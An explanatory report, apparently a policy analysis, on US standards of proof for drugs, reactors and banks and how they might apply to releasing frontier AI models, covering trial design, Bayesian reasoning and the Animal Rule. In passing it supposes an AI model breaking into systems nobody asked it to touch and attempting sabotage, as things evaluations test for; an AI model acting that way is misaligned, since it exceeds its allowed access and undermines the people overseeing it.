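# Standards of proof for AI safety: substantial evidence, reasonable assurance, and safety and soundness

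## The parts of a standard of proof

A standard of proof is a rule about how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a decision-maker may act on it. A US jury may convict only if the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a person suing over a broken contract needs to show only that her account is more likely true than not. Regulators also work under standards of proof. US law sets one test for deciding whether a company may sell a new drug, another for whether it may start up a nuclear reactor, and a third for whether it may go on running its bank as before.

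A drug needs "substantial evidence" that it works. A reactor needs "reasonable assurance" that it will not endanger the public. A bank may carry on unless its supervisor finds an "unsafe or unsound practice". The drug test rests on amendments passed in 1962, and the reactor test rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A 1966 act lets bank supervisors order banks to stop unsafe or unsound practices.

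Congress wrote none of these standards with artificial intelligence in mind. They are relevant to it because the developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release and persuade others that they decided well. Most of these models are large language models. A developer trains a neural network to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes the resulting behavior line by line, so the developer learns how the model behaves largely through tests, called evaluations. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as when testers ask it to find an exploitable flaw in a piece of software and give it as much help as they can. Others measure what it tends to do, such as when testers give it an ordinary programming job and watch whether it breaks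 into a system that nobody asked it to touch. The two kinds of evaluation support different claims, because a model that can write a working attack may almost never do so unasked, and a model that behaved well throughout a test may have lacked the ability to do harm.

### The five parts

A legal test of this sort starts with a claim specific enough to prove, such as "this drug lowers blood pressure in adults at the dose on the label" rather than "this drug is good." One party carries the burden of proof, which means it must produce the evidence and loses if the evidence is insufficient. The law may restrict which kinds of evidence count, or it may let the decision-maker weigh everything in the file. The standard of proof, in the strict sense, is how strong that evidence must be. The last part is the consequence of falling short, which can be a flat refusal or nothing at all.

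| | Drug | Reactor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 21 U.S.C. 355(d) | Atomic Energy Act section 182; 10 CFR 50.57 | 12 U.S.C. 1818 |
| **Claim** | The drug will have the effect its label promises | The plant can run without endangering the public | The bank has engaged, is engaging or is about to engage in an unsafe or unsound practice |
| **Burden** | Applicant | Applicant | Supervisor |
| **Evidence that counts** | Adequate and well-controlled investigations | The information the Commission needs for its findings | The record of a hearing on stated charges |
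| **Strength** | Experts could fairly conclude that the drug works | Reasonable assurance, short of certainty | Preponderance of the evidence |
| **If proof falls short** | No approval | No license | No order; the bank carries on |

The drug column follows the text of section 355(d) on govinfo, the federal government's online publisher. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, acting through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), must refuse an application if "there is a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug will do what its maker says, so missing evidence counts against the applicant. *Refusal to approve an NDA*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists FDA's grounds for refusing a new drug application (NDA), which also include having too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. The rule can also apply after a drug has reached the market. In USV Pharmaceutical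 v. Weinberger, which reached the Supreme Court, the maker of drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid had submitted no controlled investigations to support its claims, and FDA withdrew its approvals.

In drug law, substantial evidence is evidence that a drug works. The subsection that requires it also lists separate safety grounds for refusing approval, including that the tests "do not show that such drug is safe". The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for applicants, accordingly treats substantial evidence as necessary but not sufficient for approval, because the agency must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anyone who proposes "the drug standard" for AI safety has to say whether the developer would be proving that a model is safe, that it is useful, or that a particular safeguard works.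 The last of these is closest to what substantial evidence covers, because a developer claims that a safeguard will have an effect.

The wording for reactors is looser. *Expectations for New Reactor Reviews* (Brown, 2018) is a memorandum on the law that Frederick Brown wrote for his staff when he headed the office for new reactors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It quotes Section 182, which lets the Commission demand whatever information it needs to find that a plant will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress defined neither "reasonable" nor "adequate", and the NRC has inferred that some risk is tolerable. The regulation on operating licenses, the eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, makes reasonable assurance one of several findings the Commission must make before it can issue a license. The applicant bears the burden of proof because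 the Commission cannot issue a license without those findings. The NRC included the same finding in Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules in the eCFR.

Bank law instead puts the burden of proof on the supervising agency. A bank needs a charter to open, but it does not have to keep proving that it is sound. Under section 1818, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, the agency serves a notice of charges that states the facts and then holds a hearing. It may order the bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice only if the hearing record has "established" the practice or the bank consents. When waiting for the hearing would probably weaken the bank or hurt its depositors, the agency may issue a temporary order first. Congress left "unsafe or unsound practice" undefined, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal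 Deposit Insurance Corporation have defined it in a rule that takes effect on November 2, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely to harm them or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk if it continues.

When there is no evidence, the burden of proof alone determines the outcome. If no one has any evidence about whether a drug, a reactor or a bank is safe, the drug can't be sold and the reactor can't run, but the bank can keep operating. For a technology that both developers and regulators know little about, the choice of who carries the burden may well matter more than the choice of adjective before "evidence".

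### Preponderance of the evidence

Preponderance of the evidence is the ordinary standard in American civil suits. A party meets it by showing that a claim is more likely true than not, meaning that its probability is above 50 percent. Suppose a homeowner sues an electrician, claiming that bad wiring he installed caused a fire. She wins if her evidence makes the claim 55 percent likely, but loses if it is exactly 50 percent likely, because she has the burden of proof.

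The Supreme Court held in Steadman v. SEC (1981) that preponderance is also the standard for formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, and section 1818 applies that act's procedures to bank hearings. Neither the drug test nor the reactor test has a number of this kind. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, but the law does not specify whether it means a probability of 0.9 or 0.999.

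A probability stated in a claim is separate from the standard for proving that claim. When the two bank agencies proposed their rule, some commenters asked them to specify that "likely" harm means harm with a probability of at least 51 percent. The agencies kept "likely" as proposed. Had they adopted the figure, it would have been part of the claim ("this practice has at least a 51 percent chance of doing material harm"), whereas the preponderance standard concerns how well the supervisor must prove that claim. Similarly, an AI evaluator might claim that "this model will attempt sabotage in fewer than one task in a million." The standard of proof determines how confident the evaluator must be that the claim is true. A small test can produce a very reassuring estimate but leave the evaluator very unsure of it.

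### Two meanings of "substantial evidence"

Congress gave "substantial evidence" a demanding definition in drug law. It means "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect. The definition specifies both the kind of evidence required and how strong it must be.

Almost everywhere else in administrative law, "substantial evidence" is the test courts use to check an agency's findings of fact. This report calls the courts' test "substantial-evidence review" to keep the two apart. The test grew out of labor law. In 1935 Congress provided that the findings of the National Labor Relations Board should stand if evidence supported them, and the Supreme Court read "evidence" to mean "substantial evidence", as it recounted in Universal Camera v. NLRB. Chief Justice Hughes (1938)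 gave the standard definition in *Edison Co. v. Labor Board*, which lawyers cite as Consolidated Edison v. NLRB. He wrote that substantial evidence is more than a mere scintilla, and enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate to support the conclusion. A year later, in *Labor Board v. Columbian Enameling & Stamping Co*, Stone (1939) compared it to the evidence that requires a trial judge to leave a question to the jury.

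Substantial evidence can require little, as the Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill, Acting Commissioner of Social Security* (2019) shows. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker with degenerative disc disease, applied for disability benefits, and his eligibility depended on whether he could still find less physical work. A vocational expert testified that the national economy had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters, figures she said came partly from her own market surveys. Biestek's lawyer asked to see the surveys. The expert declined because they were part of her client files, and the administrative judge did not make her produce them. Biestek argued that such testimony could never be substantial evidence, but the Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that producing the data would have been better practice, but that a court must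 look at each case as a whole and the threshold "is not high". In another benefits case, the Southern District of California's *Korngold v. Saul* (2019) placed that threshold below a preponderance.

Both meanings occur in section 355. The strict definition covers only subsections (d) and (e), on refusing and withdrawing approval. The phrase has the courts' meaning in subsection (h), on appeals, which makes the Secretary's findings of fact conclusive "if supported by substantial evidence". If FDA refuses a drug because its trials were badly controlled and the company appeals, FDA needs only the undemanding kind of substantial evidence to defend its factual findings in court, even though the company needed the strict kind to win approval. Judges who find the trials convincing might still have to let those findings stand.

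The two meanings of "substantial evidence" differ greatly when applied to AI. Suppose a developer's chief scientist testifies that internal tests found no dangerous capability in a new model, but keeps the test data confidential. If an agency relied on that testimony, its finding could well survive substantial-evidence review, depending on the witness's credibility and the rest of the record. The testimony would fail a test modeled on section 355(d), because it is not a controlled investigation. If a legislature wrote "substantial evidence" into an AI statute without saying which meaning it intended, it would leave largely open what proof the statute requires.

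### How the costs of error set the required strength

The usual view in decision theory is that the strength of proof required should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. This is why showing that a reactor is safe should take stronger proof than a plaintiff's claim over a burned house. A short calculation makes this rule exact.

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a product is safe. Let *B* be the benefit lost by refusing a product that is in fact safe, and *L* the net loss from approving one that is in fact unsafe. Approval brings the benefit *B* with probability *p* and the loss *L* with probability 1 − *p*. Refusal brings neither. Approval is therefore the better bet when

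*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, so that *L* = *B*, the threshold is 1/2. This is the preponderance standard, and it suits an ordinary lawsuit, where wrongly taking $10,000 from the defendant is about as bad as wrongly denying it to the plaintiff. If approving an unsafe product is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, so that *L* = 99*B*, the threshold rises to 99/100. A product that is 95 percent likely to be safe then fails, because the expected loss from approval, 0.05 × 99*B* = 4.95*B*, is more than five times the expected benefit, 0.95*B*. The threshold reaches 1 only if the benefit is zero or the loss is infinite, so a regulator that sees any value in nuclear power has no reason to insist on certainty. Brown similarly told his reviewers not to base their findings on "absolute certainty or risk avoidance."

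FDA reasons this way when it says that a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. Some commenters made a similar argument to the bank agencies, objecting that a supervisor who must wait until harm is "likely" cannot act on risks that are improbable but very costly. If *L* = 99*B*, the supervisor should step in as soon as the chance that a practice is unsafe passes 1 percent, which few people would call "likely". The agencies replied that the word strikes the right balance of probability, clarity and simplicity. That reply is hard to defend unless *L* is only modestly larger than *B* for most of the practices that supervisors meet.

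The formula leaves out the option of waiting. If another year of testing would settle whether a product is safe, refusing it today forfeits only that year's benefit. If *L* = *B* and the delay would forfeit a tenth of *B*, the threshold for approving now rises from 0.5 to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. More proof should therefore be required before approval when further tests would be quick and informative than when they would teach little.

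The required probability of safety also depends on whose losses are included in *L*. Suppose that *L* = 99*B* for society as a whole, but the developer of an AI model would receive all of the benefit and bear only 1/99 of the loss. The two mistakes would then be equally bad for the developer, so it would release the model once the probability of safety was more than 50 percent, while the threshold for society as a whole would be 99 percent.

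## What substantial evidence requires of a drug

From 1938 until 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States mainly had to satisfy the government that the drug was safe (*Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*). The 1962 amendments added the requirement of substantial evidence and extended it to drugs the government had already cleared. Manufacturers had two years to gather the evidence, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning* (1973). The FDA had to re-evaluate more than 4,000 applications that it had approved on safety grounds alone (*Cooper Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner, Federal Food and Drug Administration*).

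### The grounds for refusal

The requirement is in section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 355(d)). The text on govinfo lists seven grounds, any one of which requires FDA to refuse an application after offering the applicant a hearing.

| Clause | FDA must refuse if | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant's investigations lack adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe | Safety |
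| 2 | The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe | Safety |
| 3 | The manufacturing methods and controls cannot preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity | Manufacturing |
| 4 | FDA has too little information, from the application or elsewhere, to tell whether the drug is safe | Safety |
| 5 | There is a lack of substantial evidence that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions of use on the label | Effectiveness |
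| 6 | The application lacks the required patent information | Patents |
| 7 | The label is false or misleading | Labeling |

Clause 5 requires proof that a drug works under the conditions of use on its label. A company that has shown its drug lowers blood pressure in adults at 10 milligrams a day has not shown that it works in children or at half the dose.

An applicant must prove that its drug is both safe and effective, according to the court in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, where FDA had found no substantial evidence for a drug called Cothyrobal. FDA can deny an applicant a hearing when the evidence plainly includes no adequate and well-controlled investigation. The court in the Cooper Laboratories case upheld an order that FDA had issued under this summary procedure. The Supreme Court had already accepted such procedures in *Hynson*, reasoning in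 a passage quoted in a later opinion on Justia that due process does not require a hearing for an application that cannot succeed.

### The separate wording for safety

The safety clauses set a different kind of requirement from clause 5, the only one that mentions substantial evidence. Clause 1 requires the applicant to test for harm by every reasonably applicable method, though it does not call for a control group or set a number of trials. The list of such methods grows as science advances. Congress allowed for this in the subsection on withdrawal, which requires FDA to withdraw an approval if tests by new methods, taken together with the older evidence, reveal that the drug "is not shown to be safe". A company can therefore lose its approval without proof that the drug does harm.

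FDA's regulations in the eCFR make the same distinction. A company cannot support a claim of effectiveness with uncontrolled studies alone, but such studies "may yield valuable data regarding safety". This makes sense because some harms are easy to spot without a comparison group. If a healthy 30-year-old's liver fails a week after she starts a drug, her doctor has good reason to suspect the drug, whereas a gradual fall in blood pressure could have many causes.

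FDA warns that a trial large enough to show that a drug works can be too small or too short to show that it is safe. For example, if a drug kills one patient in 1,000, the chance that it kills none of the 300 people who take it in a trial is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent.

Because no drug is harmless, FDA judges safety by weighing benefits against risks. Congress requires it to use a structured framework for this, but has specified that the framework does not change the criteria for approval.

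If an AI safety statute required only substantial evidence in the drug sense, a developer could meet it by proving that its model writes good software, even if the model also writes effective malware. Clauses 1 and 2 are closer to what most people who invoke the drug standard seem to want. A rule like clause 1 would require a developer to test for dangerous behavior by every reasonably applicable method, and under a rule like clause 2 the developer would be denied clearance if the results were inconclusive. A clearance might not last long, since researchers keep inventing new ways to test models.

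Even the safety wording would need changes. Drug law assesses safety under the conditions of use on the label, and a developer could write a label that forbids every dangerous use. A finding that the model is safe when used as directed would then not cover misuse by criminals. Benefits and risks are also harder to weigh for AI. A patient who takes a drug receives its benefit and bears most of its risk, but a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. FDA has met a related difficulty with medical devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, FDA's device center is considering competence tests like those for human clinicians because exhaustive testing may be impractical.

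### An adequate and well-controlled investigation

Suppose a company gives a new blood pressure drug to 200 people with high readings, and three months later their average reading has fallen by 8 points. The fall may have nothing to do with the drug. Under section 314.126 of FDA's regulations, the purpose of a clinical investigation is to distinguish a drug's effect from "other influences", such as spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. The section then lists the features of an adequate and well-controlled study, each of which removes a possible source of error.

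**Control.** People tend to enroll in a blood pressure trial when their readings are unusually high, and such readings tend to fall without treatment. A control group measures that fall. If readings drop by 8 points in people who take the drug and by 6 in similar people who do not, the drug can account for only 2 points. Giving the control group a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same, also removes the effect of expecting to get better from the comparison. The regulation recognizes comparisons with other doses, no treatment or an existing drug and, in special circumstances, with records of past patients.

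If a study finds that a new drug does as well as an existing one, either both worked or neither did. The company must therefore explain why the study could have detected a difference, for instance by citing earlier trials in which the existing drug beat a placebo. An AI developer has the same problem if it reports that a new safeguard stops as many attacks as the last one, but nobody has ever compared the last one with no safeguard.

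**Selection.** The company must have adequate assurance that its subjects have the condition it is studying. If half of them had normal blood pressure and were only nervous at the first reading, the trial would provide little evidence about people with high blood pressure.

If doctors decide who receives the drug, they may give it to the patients they think can tolerate it, who are likely to be healthier to begin with. Random assignment keeps a patient's prospects from influencing which treatment she receives. The groups then differ only by chance at the start of the trial, even in traits that nobody measured.

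**Blinding.** A patient who knows she is on the new drug may relax, and a nurse who knows it may take a second reading when the first looks too high. In a double-blind trial, neither knows. Blinding can fail, and FDA's 2026 draft guidance gives the example of a drug with a telltale side effect. Patients may guess which group they are in, and the guess could affect how far they walk in a six-minute walking test. FDA says such a flaw can disqualify even a randomized, placebo-controlled trial.

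The **endpoint** is the outcome that the trial measures, and the method of assessing it must be well defined and reliable. A blood pressure reading taken after the patient has sat at rest for five minutes meets this requirement more easily than a doctor's impression that the patient is doing better, because the doctor's hopes can influence that impression. FDA prefers endpoints that reflect how patients feel, function or survive. Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, meaning that it is used in place of outcomes such as strokes, and its use needs a separate justification.

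**Protocol.** The company sets out its objectives and planned analysis in a protocol. Without one, it could measure 20 outcomes and report whichever came out best. If the drug does nothing and each outcome independently has a 2.5 percent chance of looking favorable, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. The regulation allows a protocol with no analysis plan if the company later explains how it chose its methods, but in the draft guidance FDA expects the company to specify its primary analysis in advance.

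**Analysis.** The analysis must suit the data and check that the groups were comparable. It must also account for any early looks at the results, since a company that checks every month and stops at the first good result has many chances to get one by luck. Missing data can also bias the results. If patients whose blood pressure stays high drop out, the average among those who remain will overstate the drug's effect.

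These features all apply to a single study, so a company could still run several and submit only the best. An inert drug tested in five independent trials has about a 12 percent chance of passing at least one. FDA may therefore refuse an application that omits one of the company's own investigations without explaining why, and it weighs failed trials along with successful ones. The company must also test a drug that is standardized for identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, so that the results apply to a specific product. An AI developer that tested one version of a model and released another would violate a rule like this.

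The director of FDA's drug center can waive any of the listed features for a particular study if the study would still yield substantial evidence without it.

### From two trials to one

Section 505(d) uses the plural "investigations" without specifying a number. For decades FDA generally read it as requiring at least two successful randomized, double-blind trials, according to Steinbrook's (2026) *Outrage of the Month* column for the consumer group Public Citizen. In 1997 Congress amended the definition to let FDA treat one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation, together with confirmatory evidence, as substantial evidence if it determines, "based on relevant science", that they are enough. Confirmatory evidence is further data that can replace the second trial, and the company may obtain it before or after the first trial.

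The exception became common. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, cataloged the studies linked to every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward the most common number of studies per approval was one. Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's center for biological products, and Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, later announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argued that two trials made sense when biologists understood less about how drugs work. They said a second trial adds less now that a company can show its drug hits its biological target and changes intermediate measurements as expected. A second trial also costs between $30 million and $150 million and can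 take years.

Former officials first objected to how the change was announced. Peter Pitts, once an associate commissioner, complained to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that a two-page opinion piece had replaced a detailed explanation, and asked whether the two men had consulted anyone. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, was milder, saying that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supportive evidence, but that such a short article could not provide the clarifications a policy needs. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the drug center, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change was one of his reasons for leaving. Steinbrook asked whether the default was official policy or the personal view of two officials who might soon leave.

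FDA answered part of this in June 2026 with the draft guidance, which offers two routes to approval on a single trial. A company can pair an ordinary adequate and well-controlled trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which FDA expects to come from other controlled trials. These might test the same drug in a closely related disease, or approved drugs that work in the same way. A company without such evidence needs a "highly persuasive" trial, and early-phase data may then be enough to confirm the result. Such a trial would typically enroll a broad population at many sites and measure an outcome such as death or irreversible illness. Its results should also be consistent across other endpoints and patient subgroups.

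FDA may still recommend a second trial when the first covers too narrow a population or leaves safety questions unresolved, though the company can propose a better single trial instead. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the draft could shift the burden onto FDA to justify a second trial. The statute still puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but reviewers who must explain why they want more evidence will probably ask for it less often.

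FDA has not finalized the guidance. The draft is marked "not for implementation", and its comment period ran until September 22, 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026). The current final guidance dates from 1998. Even if FDA finalizes the new draft, it will not be binding. The two officials who wrote the journal article have left their posts. Steinbrook reported Prasad's departure, and BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* names Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner.

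### What one positive trial proves

Trials commonly use a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which means that a drug with no effect has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. A trial's power is the chance that a working drug will pass. Suppose that the power is 90 percent and that companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. On average, 90 of the working drugs and 22.5 of the 900 inert ones will pass. A drug that has passed one trial therefore has an 80 percent chance of working (90/112.5).

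If FDA requires two independent trials, 81 of the 100 working drugs pass both, but only about 0.56 inert drugs do. The chance that a passing drug works rises to more than 99 percent, but FDA turns away 19 working drugs instead of 10.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Each positive trial multiplies the odds that the drug works by the ratio of the power to the significance level:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × 0.90/0.025 = odds before the trial × 36.

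If a drug has a 10 percent chance of working before any trial (the prior), the odds that it works are 1 to 9. One positive trial raises the odds to 4 to 1, and a second raises them to 144 to 1. With a prior of 50 percent, one positive trial raises the odds to 36 to 1.

| Prior chance that the drug works | After one positive trial | After two positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42% | 96% |
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% |
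| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Prasad and Makary acknowledge that a second trial cuts the chance of a false positive for an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argue that it can be dropped because modern companies seldom test inert substances. In the table's terms, they claim that most drugs now enter their main trial with a prior nearer to 50 percent than to 10. If so, a second trial would add little certainty. But they offer no estimate of the prior. Their best example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts and whose benefit later showed up in national death rates. One success is little evidence of how many drugs with an equally plausible mechanism have failed.

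FDA largely concedes the point about priors in the draft. It says that the appropriate significance level depends on the prior probability that the drug works, and that 0.025 may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug with a poorly understood mechanism. FDA gives no figures, but we can calculate them from the odds formula. At a prior of 10 percent, the starting odds are nine times worse than at 50 percent, so the significance level has to be nine times smaller, about 0.0028, for one positive trial to give the same 97 percent confidence at the same power.

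The standard of proof also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. FDA says that it may accept a level above 0.025 for some drugs, for example when a disease is deadly and has no treatment, because refusing a working drug would then be especially harmful. If approving a useless drug is nine times as bad as refusing a useful one, the required probability that the drug works is 0.9, and a drug with an 80 percent probability falls short. If the two errors are equally bad, the required probability is 0.5, and the same drug passes. Doctors for America (2026), a physicians' group, accepts flexibility in how companies generate evidence for rare diseases, but would still require them to show that a drug works.

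The draft could lead FDA to count early-phase results twice. These results can raise the prior and so justify an ordinary significance level, and on the second route they can also serve as the confirmatory evidence. Using the same results for both purposes would make FDA more confident than the data warrant.

Prasad and Makary responded to the charge that they were lowering standards by saying that FDA had approved ineffective drugs even when it asked for two trials, and that no number of trials can make up for a poor control group or an analysis devised afterward. They added that reviewers with one trial to read would scrutinize it more closely. They are right about quality, which is a reason to insist on good trials, but two good trials are still better than one. We don't yet know whether reviewers will use the time they save to read more closely. Steinbrook doubts that the agency applies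 any consistent standard. He notes that in March 2026 it approved leucovorin for a rare neurological condition based on published case reports and its own review of the literature.

A better argument for one trial is that a larger trial can protect against chance at least as well as two ordinary ones. Califf came close to making this argument when he said that the large heart trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical criteria of two. At a prior of 10 percent, a single trial with a significance level of about 0.0007 gives the same 99.3 percent confidence as two ordinary trials. By the usual sample-size formula, keeping its power at 90 percent takes about 90 percent more patients than one ordinary trial, which is slightly fewer than two trials need, and two trials together have a power of only 81 percent.

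Its main advantage is that it protects against mistakes in the design. FDA notes that two different trials may be more persuasive than two identical ones, because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a trial's design has a flaw that lets any inert drug pass, and keep the power at 90 percent for simplicity. With a prior of 10 percent, one positive trial now leaves only a 58 percent chance that the drug works. A second positive trial of the same design raises this to 64 percent, while one with a different design, whose flaws are independent of the first's, raises it to 94 percent. Like a company that repeats its own trial design, an AI developer who runs the same evaluation a thousand times removes nearly all of the chance error but does not correct a flaw in the evaluation itself.

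## What drug law accepts when human trials cannot be run

Some drugs treat conditions that researchers cannot ethically cause. Smallpox, for example, no longer occurs naturally, so testing a smallpox drug on patients would require infecting healthy volunteers. Drug law still requires substantial evidence for such drugs, but it accepts other ways of supplying it. AI developers face the same difficulty with catastrophic harms. A controlled trial of whether a new model helps terrorists cause epidemics would require giving the model to some of them.

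### The Animal Rule

Since July 2002, FDA has been able to approve certain drugs based on evidence that they work in animals. It set out this regulation, which it calls the Animal Rule, in *New Drug and Biological Drug Products; Evidence Needed to Demonstrate Effectiveness* (2002). The rule covers drugs against lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. A company may use it only if exposing volunteers would be unethical, field studies after an accident or attack have not been feasible, and no other route to approval is open. FDA's reviewers make the final decision on whether a human trial would be unethical.

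The animal studies must be adequate and well controlled, and must establish that the drug is "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans." FDA will treat them as substantial evidence only if they meet four conditions.

The first condition is a reasonably good understanding of how the substance does harm and how the drug prevents it. Companies with human trials don't have to meet this condition, because FDA will approve a drug that demonstrably works in people even if nobody knows why. One commenter asked the agency to drop the condition, objecting that it is hard to say when anyone understands a mechanism reasonably well. FDA replied that the degree of understanding needed would be a matter of judgment. It kept the condition because understanding the mechanism gives a reason to expect that a result in animals will hold in people. If a poison blocks an enzyme that monkeys and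 humans share, and an antidote frees that enzyme in monkeys, the antidote will probably do the same in humans.

The company must also show the effect in more than one species that experts expect to respond as humans do, unless a single species is a well-characterized model for the disease. Another commenter argued that repeated studies in one species should be enough. FDA replied that repetition makes the finding more credible only for that species, and that an effect in a second species makes it more likely that the finding applies to humans. It added that many treatments have worked in animals and then failed in people.

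Third, the endpoint must be clearly related to the benefit patients need, usually survival or the prevention of major illness. A drug that only lowered a monkey's temperature would not qualify. Finally, the company needs enough data on how animals and humans absorb and respond to the drug to choose an effective human dose.

The Animal Rule applies only to effectiveness. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains that a company must still demonstrate the drug's safety in humans. Companies can usually do this because healthy volunteers can take an antidote without being poisoned.

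### Tecovirimat and smallpox

On July 13, 2018, FDA approved tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that SIGA Technologies sells as TPOXX. According to its FDA-approved label, the drug blocks a protein that the virus needs to spread from cell to cell. All orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, have nearly the same protein. In cell cultures, tecovirimat stopped smallpox virus and monkeypox virus at about the same concentrations.

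In the main animal studies, researchers infected macaques with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus instead of using smallpox virus. They waited until the animals were ill, then treated them for 14 days.

| Study | Animal | Treatment began | Survived on placebo | Survived on tecovirimat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Macaque | Day 4 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | Macaque | Day 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
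| 3 | Macaque | Day 4 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Macaque | Day 5 | Same group | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Macaque | Day 6 | Same group | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | Rabbit | Day 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 5 | Rabbit | Day 4 | No placebo group | 7 of 8 |

In the four studies with a placebo group, all 26 animals on placebo died, while 24 of the 27 that began treatment on day 4 survived. The result for day 6 was weaker, and with so few animals it could have been due to chance.

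To choose a human dose, the company measured how much tecovirimat reached the blood. Adults who took 600 milligrams twice a day had higher blood levels than the animals that survived. The safety evidence came from a trial in 449 healthy adults, of whom 359 took tecovirimat and 90 took a placebo, according to FDA's *Drug Trial Snapshot*.

A company whose drug is approved under the Animal Rule still has duties after approval. It must tell patients that the evidence of effectiveness comes only from animals, and it must accept any limits on distribution that FDA considers necessary for safe use. It must also plan a field study and run it once doing so is feasible and ethical. FDA may withdraw the approval if the study fails to confirm the benefit. When FDA approved the intravenous form of tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, its approval letter included instructions for filing the final reports under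 these requirements. But a field study of the drug cannot begin unless smallpox returns. A safeguard against AI-assisted biological attacks would face a similar problem, since the decisive evidence would come only from an attack.

### A partial test in humans

Because the macaques were infected with monkeypox virus, the studies also suggested that tecovirimat would work against mpox, the disease this virus causes in people. In *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat*, Russo, Grosenbach, Brasel and colleagues (2018) thought this would be difficult to check because outbreaks were infrequent and occurred where controlled trials would be hard to run. A global outbreak in 2022 gave researchers the opportunity to run two randomized trials, PALM007 and STOMP. Tecovirimat did not make patients' skin lesions heal faster in either trial.

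European regulators authorized tecovirimat for mpox on the basis of an animal model, according to PharmTech (2026). On March 26, 2026, the medicines committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended ending that use (EMA, *Tecovirimat SIGA*). EMA cited four studies in which lesions healed no faster with the drug than with a placebo. It left the authorization for smallpox in place.

The trials may have failed because patients started treatment too late. In *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) infected 32 macaques with mpox virus and randomly divided them into four groups of eight. One group was untreated, and the others started tecovirimat on day 2, day 5 or day 9. Only two of the eight animals that started on day 2 developed lesions that progressed beyond the first stage. Starting on day 5 reduced the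 number of such lesions, but starting on day 9, four days after the first lesions appeared, made little difference. Patients joined the human trials a median of six days (PALM007) and eight days (STOMP) after their symptoms began. Lesions also took as long to heal in treated macaques as in untreated ones, even when the drug had suppressed the virus, so healing time may have been a poor endpoint.

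This explanation is plausible, and the weaker result for day 6 in the original studies fits it. But SIGA funded the new study, and SIGA employees helped design and analyze it. The staff who counted the lesions knew which animals had received the drug. The researchers proposed the explanation after the human trials had failed. Only a trial of early treatment in people can test it.

According to Medical Brief, FDA has said that tecovirimat's failure to speed healing in mpox does not mean it will fail against smallpox. That is true, but the failure should still reduce confidence in the drug. Suppose the animal studies justified 80 percent confidence that tecovirimat works against smallpox in people. Suppose also that the mpox trials had a 50 percent chance of failing if the drug works against smallpox, because patients started treatment late, and were almost certain to fail if it does not. Their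 failure would then lower the odds that the drug works against smallpox from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1, or about 67 percent confidence.

### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

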